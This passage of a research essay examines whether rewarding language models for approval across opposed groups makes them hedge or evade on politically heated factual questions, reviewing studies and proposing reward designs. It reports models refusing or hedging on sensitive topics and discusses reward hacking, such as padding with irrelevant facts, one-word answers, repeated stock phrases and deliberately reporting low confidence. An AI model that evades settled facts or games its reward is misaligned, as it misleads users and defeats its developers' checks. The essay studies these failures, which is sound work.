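Researchers can also miss evasion if they discard refusals. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) asked models for facts on various topics and found that about 70 percent of the failed responses concerned the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. All of those came from two Mistral models. Some may have been technical errors, but dropping them would remove what may be the most evasive responses and make c look too small.

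Errors in the uncertainty ratings can make c look too large. Suppose a model responds only to evidence, and heated questions tend to be less settled than calm ones. Let ρ be the correlation between heat and true uncertainty, and let r be the reliability of the ratings, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences. In a regression without the US term, and with heat and true uncertainty in standard deviations, the coefficient on heat comes out at:

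bρ(1 − r)/(1 − rρ²)

If ρ is 0.5 and r is 0.7, this is 0.18b, so the model would appear to react to politics about a fifth as strongly as to evidence, even though it doesn't react to politics at all. If several independent panels rated each question, the ratings would be more reliable and researchers could estimate r.

### Human rights for 205 groups

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this whole regression. The closest study keeps the correct answer the same and changes who the question is about.

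In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 23 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as whether a group should have the right to own property. They repeated each question for 205 national and ethnic groups. They counted an answer as hedged if it brought in an opposing view, unless it only did so to refute that view. One answer about people's right to return to their country included a section of arguments against that right, citing national security. The researchers expected models to say yes for every group because human rights apply to everyone.

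Hedging depended significantly on the group in four of the seven models. The evidence is very strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which hedged at least once for 28.6 percent of the groups. It is much weaker for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, with p-values between 0.015 and 0.036.

Javed and colleagues also conclude that a group's identity predicts hedging better than whether the group is stateless or its country is in conflict. They base this on Cramér's V, a measure of association that tends to be higher when there are more categories. With 205 groups and 4,738 answers per model, V would be about √(204/4738), or 0.21, even if models hedged at random. Six of the seven models scored between 0.20 and 0.24 for hedging, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.31, was well above the chance level.

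Hedging was weakly linked to conflict in every model with reported results, which counts somewhat against political heat as the explanation. However, the conflict index measures violence rather than political disagreement. It puts Brazil and Mexico in the same "extreme" category as Palestine, although Western voters argue far less about the rights of Brazilians. Partisan gaps in opinion about each group would be a better measure of political heat.

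Adding "Given their history" to the questions increased hedging in all seven models, and with the phrase added, hedging varied significantly by group in every model. The phrase made the political context more prominent without changing the right in question. No model hedged about slavery or torture, while models hedged most, on average, about the right to take part in elections. The hedging about elections could reflect political controversy or real legal questions about who counts as a citizen.

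These results are modest evidence for a positive c. They concern what people should be allowed to do, so they may not apply to factual questions such as whether a law reduced employment.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses a similar method to study refusals. Models developed in China were substantially more likely to refuse a request about China than an otherwise identical request about a foreign country. This shows that political sensitivity can change a model's behavior even when the task stays the same. But avoiding offense to one government is a different problem from trying to please two opposed groups of voters.

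### False balance on settled science

Climate change and vaccines should be good topics for testing whether models back away from settled facts when the politics is heated. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested three small open models on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The user either asked neutrally or expressed concern, mild skepticism or strong skepticism. The study collected 135,000 responses to single questions and ran some longer conversations.

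An AI judge gave all three models' answers false-balance scores near zero at every level of user skepticism, so none of the models shifted toward presenting two sides as equal. On climate change, Llama asserted the scientific consensus nearly three times as often when the user was strongly skeptical. Qwen asserted it somewhat more often and in a softer tone, while Mistral barely changed.

There were some failures. When users were skeptical about vaccines, Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly weaker. As users grew more skeptical about climate change over five turns, Llama stated basic facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly.

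This is decent evidence against the strongest version of the worry, at least for these models. A model that treated everything heated as unsettled should have produced a lot of false balance about climate change, even for neutral users. But Cheon varied the user's attitude and didn't compare heated topics with calm ones, so the study can't rule out a smaller effect from how politically heated a topic is. The models also have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chatbots are thought to have, and their developers may have trained them differently.

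### Confidence where the evidence is weak

Several studies find models failing in the opposite way, by sounding sure when they shouldn't. This means that b is too small.

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three models a passage about a political party's position and asked what the party thought. The questions came from voting guides for the 2025 German and Dutch elections. In some versions, the researchers removed the passage, made it vague or added a contradictory one. AI judges scored the answers for faithfulness, impartiality and how well their certainty matched the evidence. These are the average scores for Germany:

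| Evidence | Score |
|---|---|
| Clear | 97% |
| Missing | 86% |
| Vague | 85% |
| Contradictory | 80% |

When the passage was vague, the models often attributed a position to it without mentioning the vagueness. When two passages contradicted each other, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash frequently based their answers on the first one, except in the Dutch test. When the passage was missing, GPT-5.4 always declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen usually reported that the evidence was missing, but sometimes answered from memory anyway.

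Every question was about party politics, so the study can't estimate c. It shows only how models respond to weak evidence on political topics, which is b + d in the regression. The models often adjusted too little when the evidence was weak.

The models toned down parties' language, especially that of the far-right AfD. Replacing the party names with labels such as "Party A" reduced this softening, most of all for the AfD, which suggests that models treat some language more cautiously because of who said it. But in the Dutch test, the pattern appeared only when models answered in English, and the judges agreed less about softened language than about other signs of bias.

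Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, had an AI agent search for contested topics on which GPT-4o-mini used no hedge words in more than a third of its answers. One search method proposed an average of 7.5 patterns per run, of which 6.2 held up in a fresh test. When GPT-4o-mini proposed patterns by describing its own habits, only 0.85 of 7.5 held up. The study doesn't report a search for settled topics on which the model hedges too much, which would be more relevant here. Its high failure rates also show why researchers should choose their questions in advance, since anyone who checks enough political topics will find a few with unusually high hedging by chance.

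Models also respond only somewhat to missing information on calm subjects. In the trivia test by Sadi and colleagues, removing a key detail from a question raised the rate of hedging on correct answers from 8.2 to 16.4 percent, but only 5.7 percent of answers to the incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed. Because b and c measure different things, a model can be overconfident in general and still be evasive about politics.

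### Caution without politics

Models can also sound overcautious on subjects unrelated to party politics. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared advice from four inexpensive models with the top-voted comments on 11,565 posts in a Reddit relationship forum. The models recognized many of the same problems as the commenters but were less likely to recommend leaving. On a scale where higher scores mean more advice to leave, the gap between commenters and models widened from 0.17 to 0.34 as agreement among the commenters rose.

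At first sight, this is the reverse of what an honest hedger would do. But the high-agreement posts were those where most comments used language about leaving, so the human score was bound to be high. The models' scores also rose on those posts:

| Adviser | All posts | At least 70% of comments favor leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
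| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The human score rose by 50 percent, and the models' scores rose by between 40 and 70 percent. The models started out more cautious, but they also responded to clearer cases. Reddit voters also reward bluntness, and agreement among strangers who have heard one side of a story isn't the same as strong evidence, so van Nuenen treats the forum as a baseline for comparison, not a standard of good advice.

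*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel to hedging under pressure. The researchers asked models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers. The models added almost no unsupported qualifications when asked only to polish the text. When asked to make a results paragraph hold up under peer review, GPT-6-astra added 1.3 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Models added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns.

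Since only the request changed, this is good evidence that the prospect of criticism can make a model hedge. But asking GPT-6-astra for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of reviewers, had about 80 percent as much effect as asking for one that would hold up under review, so much of the extra caution seems to come from telling the model to check its claims. AI reviewers scored the hedged versions higher, but the human readers in a small study found them harder to read.

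Both studies make it more plausible that a model could learn to hedge when its readers are hostile. Neither tests the effect of politics, so they don't show that a model hedges when those readers are Democrats and Republicans.

### Finding out whether training caused it

Even a large, reliable c wouldn't show that training for approval caused the hedging. A model could have learned to hedge from cautious news articles or from a developer's written rules about political topics.

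Comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the chatbot made from it can show how later training affects political answers. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) made this comparison for three model families. The base models were mostly near the political center, while the chatbots answered more like strong Democrats. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) altered the internal activity of a base model and a chatbot to push them toward partisan positions. The base model wrote partisan text, but the chatbot's text stayed balanced and informative. These results show that later training changes how models handle politics but doesn't necessarily make them vaguer.

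Developers change many things between the base model and the chatbot, so this comparison can't identify the cause. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) narrows down the cause by testing copies saved after each stage of training. Later training made models more likely to agree with a view the user had stated. In one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of the user's view grew from 19 to 42 points, rising most sharply during a stage of training on preferences between pairs of answers. Researchers could run the hedging regression on the same saved copies.

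That still wouldn't isolate cross-group approval, because people may prefer an answer for its tone, length or accuracy. A better experiment would start with one model that can already follow instructions and train two copies of it. Both would use the same prompts, the same raters and the same number of training steps. One copy's reward would be the lower of the left's and the right's approval, and the other's would be the average approval of all raters. The effect of requiring approval from both sides is then:

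(c after − c before, both sides) − (c after − c before, average)

Suppose c rises from 5 to 25 points in the copy trained to please both sides, and from 5 to 12 in the other. The effect of requiring cross-group approval is then 20 − 7 = 13 points. Without the second copy, researchers would have attributed all 20 points to it. They should keep the test questions out of training and repeat the experiment several times, since two training runs can differ by chance. With a third copy, trained on accuracy, they could measure how much of the change comes from further training of any kind.

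Researchers should first run an easier check by showing Democrats and Republicans two correct answers to a question that is factually settled but politically heated. The answers should be identical except that one hedges the main claim. If both groups prefer the direct answer, rewarding their approval should make the model hedge less.

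## Rewarding information as well as agreement

If both parties turn out to prefer hedged answers, collecting more ratings won't help, and developers will have to change what they reward. The obvious change is to reward information as well as agreement, though this can easily go wrong, as the minimum wage example shows.

In that example, group L thought a fall in employment of more than 2 percent was most likely, group R thought there had been no fall, and the lower of their two probabilities was a claim's approval score. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that all three outcomes are equally likely. A claim that leaves only one possible gives her log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits of information. A claim that leaves two gives her 0.585 bits, and one that leaves all three gives her nothing. Multiplying approval by information produces these scores:

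| Claim about employment | Approval | Bits | Approval × bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fell by more than 2% | 0.1 | 1.585 | 0.16 |
| It fell by up to 2% | 0.2 | 1.585 | 0.32 |
| It did not fall | 0.1 | 1.585 | 0.16 |
| It fell | 0.4 | 0.585 | 0.23 |
| It did not fall by more than 2% | 0.3 | 0.585 | 0.18 |
| It fell by more than 2%, or not at all | 0.7 | 0.585 | **0.41** |
| It fell or did not fall | 1 | 0 | 0 |

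The empty claim drops from first place to last. But the new winner restates both sides' positions and doesn't settle whether employment fell.

Giving information more weight doesn't fix this. If the score is approval × bits^k, the answer "It fell by up to 2 percent" scores highest once k is above about 1.26, regardless of what actually happened to employment.

Suppose instead that the answer must settle the question asked, whether employment fell. Four of the claims do, and "It fell" has the highest approval among them, at 0.4. Counting only the bits relevant to this question has the same effect. The either-or claim moves the reader's probability of a fall from two-thirds to one-half, a gain of 0.085 bits, so its score drops to 0.06, while the score for "It fell" stays at 0.23.

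"It fell" is the right answer if the evidence strongly favors a fall, though it omits the size. If the evidence favored no fall, "It fell" would be wrong but would still get the highest reward. A reward therefore has to count information only when it helps answer the question and the evidence supports it. For cases like California's, a good rule would also have to accept a range instead of insisting on a yes or no.

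### Truth and informativeness together

Tests of whether language models are truthful can also reward noncommittal answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions for *TruthfulQA*, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model could get a perfect truthfulness score by replying "No comment" every time. The researchers therefore also scored whether answers were informative.

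The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58 percent of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21 percent. A human participant scored 94 and 87 percent. Changing GPT-3's prompt significantly changed how often it was truthful but not how often it was both truthful and informative, so the extra truthful answers were apparently noncommittal.

Researchers still use both scores, for example in *Listen to the Layers* (2026), and report the share of answers that pass both tests. That share matters because false answers can count as informative. The rating instructions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) count "7 years of bad luck" as an informative answer to the mirror question, although it is false. A model that alternated between "No comment" and confident superstitions would score 50 percent on each test, but none of its answers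 would pass both.

A model could also get a high joint score with vague answers, because TruthfulQA only requires an informative answer to be potentially relevant. "The law had an impact on the fast-food labor market" might qualify. A stricter standard would lower approval. In the example, replacing "It fell or did not fall" with "It fell" lowers approval from 1 to 0.4.

### Rewarding more facts

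For longer answers, developers can count correct facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that rewarding only the share of claims that are correct leads to shorter, less detailed answers, because one safe claim scores as well as fifty correct ones. Adding a reward for the number of correct facts encouraged irrelevant ones. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", an early model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited many correct facts about immigration law.

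Their final reward has three parts:

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of claims that a web search supports, and T is the total number of claims. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. Chen and colleagues report that training with this reward cut the rate of unsupported claims by 23.1 percentage points and raised the number of correct facts by 23 percent, without making answers less helpful overall.

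This works on the wage question only if relevance has a large weight. Suppose the padded answer about pay contains six correct claims and the range answer contains two. Even with λ at zero, the padded answer gets 6/7 (0.86) from the first term, while the range answer gets 2/3 (0.67). The range answer wins only if the judge prefers it and μ is above 0.19.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested this method and four others and could not fully reproduce any of the published results. Their version of Chen and colleagues' method raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 35.8 to 36.9 percent, but the number of supported facts fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They used only a tenth of the original training steps, so this result is weak evidence about the full method.

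More worryingly, they found that the reward itself tended to be higher for biographies with more true but irrelevant claims, and 36 percent of the biographies from the trained model contained at least one such claim. Another method, FAITH, had the opposite effect and shortened answers to about a word. It had the highest precision on biographies, but its answers contained an average of only 0.4 supported claims.

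Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting relevance, the number of claims and the refusal rate together. That would expose both tricks, although the relevance filter makes mistakes. It matched human judgments on about 99 percent of the claims it kept but only 55 percent of those it removed.

### Requiring particular facts

A list of required facts makes padding less useful, because another fact about pay earns nothing if the list requires one about jobs. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a training method that prepares a factual checklist for each question in advance and penalizes excessive length. The reward in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is also meant to discourage padding. A language model checks each response for accuracy and scores its density, giving full marks for density to a response that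 answers the question with no extra details.

If the list for the wage question requires the range of job estimates, the answer "Researchers disagree about the law's effect on jobs" fails, no matter how much people like it.

A writer given a list of required facts can include them all but still bury the awkward one in a subordinate clause, or surround it with so many qualifications that readers miss it. Whoever writes the list can also leave that fact off.

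Requiring a text to include a fact lowers its approval by whatever amount the fact itself loses. In the invented example of two draft notes, requiring the range would lower the intercept by 0.1. The real loss may often be smaller. According to Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, the team behind the program found that people across the political spectrum liked very specific, targeted fact-checks. Some developers use minimum lengths and specificity scores for group statements, but these are cruder than requiring particular facts because they don't depend on which facts a reader needs.

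### As specific as the evidence allows

A writer who has to be specific may claim more than the evidence supports. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, offer a way to prevent this by making doubtful claims less specific rather than deleting them all. In one of their examples, a 2023 demonstration, Google's chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. If Bard had written only that the telescope had taken pictures of such a planet, it would have been right and still informative.

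Their method splits a model's answer into single claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. For any claim below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of less specific versions and rates those too. The method keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, and drops the claim only if none does. The model then combines the remaining claims into readable text.

Goren and colleagues tested their method with five models on two sets of factual questions. They measured information by how much each claim narrows down the possibilities, and compared error rates at different levels of retained information. On a summary measure of the trade-off between errors and information, their method did up to 36 percent better than simply removing uncertain claims.

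The same rule works for the minimum wage example if the confidence comes from the evidence and not from the two groups. Suppose a panel of economists gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.8. "It fell by more than 2 percent" fails at 0.5, and the either-or claim fails at 0.6. "It fell" passes at 0.9, so the writer can't use the less specific "It fell or did not fall."

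The main weakness is that Goren and colleagues mostly rely on the model's own stated confidence. A model that is also rewarded for approval could learn to report low confidence on immigration or abortion, and the method would count its vague answers as honest. An outside panel or a check against known answers would make it harder for the model to misreport its confidence.

How much approval the rule loses depends on the evidence. If the economists had assigned a probability of 0.9 to no fall, the rule would select "It did not fall", which has an approval score of only 0.1. No scoring method can avoid this loss, because group L really does think the claim is false.

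### Approval as a threshold

Some approval may still be necessary, since people ignore fact-checks they distrust. A system can require a minimum level of approval and give no reward for exceeding it. Among the drafts that meet the minimum, it would choose the most informative one that the evidence supports.

Community Notes already uses a threshold to decide which notes to show, but a model trained with RLCF would keep earning more reward as predicted approval rose above it. If that reward were capped at 0.40, the basic threshold for Helpful status, the range (0.4) and "Researchers disagree" (0.5) would both get 0.40 for approval. Even a small reward for information would then be enough for the range to score higher.

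Which claims pass depends heavily on the threshold. In the employment table, "It fell" passes at a threshold of 0.4. At 0.5, only the either-or claim and the empty claim pass. At 0.1, every claim passes, so the choice among them depends on the evidence.

Uncertain predictions bring back some of the pressure to be bland. Suppose notes' real intercepts fall in a bell curve around the predictions, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. A draft with a predicted intercept of 0.40 then has a 50 percent chance of reaching Helpful status, while a draft at 0.50 has a 98 percent chance. A writer who wants a 90 percent chance has to aim for about 0.46, and the range no longer qualifies. X ties an AI writer's daily quota to its hit rate, which makes this safety margin attractive. Developers could reduce the pressure by penalizing failures less, at least for notes that independent checkers find accurate.

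A threshold also can't help when no informative draft passes, as with the notes about the Los Angeles mayoral count. The platform then has to choose between showing nothing and showing a note that one side rejects. If it often showed such notes, people on that side would lose their main reason to trust the program.

### Rewarding novelty

Li and colleagues suggest another remedy for the bland notes they expect from RLCF. The reward could favor notes that are stylistically novel or that explore different framing or research, as well as notes with high predicted approval. They haven't tested this.

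Novel style seems easy to fake. "Economists have yet to reach a verdict" and "The jury is still out on jobs" are worded differently, but neither gives readers any information. Rewarding new research is more promising, since readers may learn something from a note that cites a payroll dataset nobody else has used. But a writer could also cite a source just because it is obscure. Trying untested styles also risks lower ratings, but it is how writers find out whether those styles work.

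Developers can instead penalize habits that spread during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model on predicted human preferences for counseling replies and short stories. Predicted approval kept rising during training, but scores on separate quality tests eventually fell. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", and about 60 percent of the counseling replies began with "Okay".

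In their alternative, a second model read 32 outputs every five training steps and looked for habits that the reward seemed to encourage. It could add one new penalty each time, and every penalty that applied to a response took 0.5 off its reward. These were the average results near the end of training:

| Task and reward | Predicted approval | Separate quality test |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling, approval only | 1.00 | 3.39 |
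| Counseling, with penalties | 0.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories, approval only | 12.19 | 56.0 |
| Stories, with penalties | 10.93 | 60.8 |

The penalties lowered predicted approval in both tasks but improved quality, and an information reward would require the same kind of tradeoff. Neither task involved politics or raters from opposed groups. With a note writer, the second model might detect that half the notes say "experts disagree" and penalize the phrase. That would help where experts agree, but it would also penalize accurate notes about California's wage law unless the model checked the evidence first. The writer could also switch to another empty phrase that the second model doesn't yet detect.

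### Asking readers what they learned

These methods all rate the text, but a platform can also test whether people learn from it. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) did this in *Birdwatch* for Community Notes, then called Birdwatch. In April 2022, they surveyed 15,935 Twitter users who didn't contribute to the program, using 46 notes. One group saw only a potentially misleading post, and another saw the post with its note. Both groups then said whether they agreed with the post's main claim. A third group saw the note and said whether it was helpful.

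People who saw a note were about 26 percent less likely to agree with the post's claim. They were also 36 percent less likely to answer "not sure". The share who strongly disagreed rose from 29 to 44 percent. The notes don't seem to have worked by making everything sound unclear, since that should have left more people unsure.

A note's ratings may also understate how much people learn from it. Nearly 80 percent of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. Yet the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the parties in how much the notes changed agreement with the post. Republicans may have learned about as much as Democrats did, despite liking the notes less.

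An earlier survey, from December 2021, compared ways of choosing notes. Notes that the bridging algorithm picked reduced agreement with the posts by 41 percent, compared with 22 percent for notes that passed the old supermajority rule. This is evidence against the idea that a bridging algorithm must favor less informative notes. But the comparison used only 38 notes, and the team used the same survey to choose the algorithm, which tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's advantage. The April survey had no supermajority group for comparison.

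Twitter said in 2022 that in three such surveys, people who saw a note were 20 to 40 percent less likely to agree with the post. These surveys monitor the program but don't affect any note's status. X publishes the scoring code and the source text of its Community Notes Guide, so outsiders can check how the algorithm sets a note's status.

Surveys would be an expensive way to judge individual notes. If a note lowered agreement with a post from 40 to 30 percent, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. They would also have to make the test harder to game before using it as a reward. These surveys used only posts that a note had called misleading, so any drop in agreement counted as a success, and a writer could do well by casting doubt on everything. Adding accurate posts with misleading notes would show whether readers had learned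 the facts or just become suspicious.

### Keeping facts and values apart

The April survey also asked people whether the post was "accurate", and this was the only question on which the notes had no significant effect. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that many people accept that a specific claim is wrong but still call the post accurate because they feel it reflects a larger truth.

A note or chatbot answer could apply this by reporting facts and disputed values separately. For the wage law, it might read: "Estimates of the effect on fast-food jobs run from a 3.5 percent loss to a small gain. People disagree about whether higher pay is worth a loss of that size." Reviewers would check the first sentence against the studies. Raters from both sides would judge whether the second describes their views fairly, but they couldn't get the numbers removed by withholding approval.

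A writer could try to avoid the factual check by presenting a factual question as a matter of values, as in "Whether the law hurt employment depends on your priorities." Reviewers can catch this by asking whether new data could change the answer. If payroll records could show whether the law hurt employment, the question is factual.

Separating the two may reduce approval less than the other methods do. A supporter of the wage law can accept a 3.5 percent loss as one credible estimate and still think the raise was worth it. Some people will dislike the number anyway, and the survey didn't test notes in this format.
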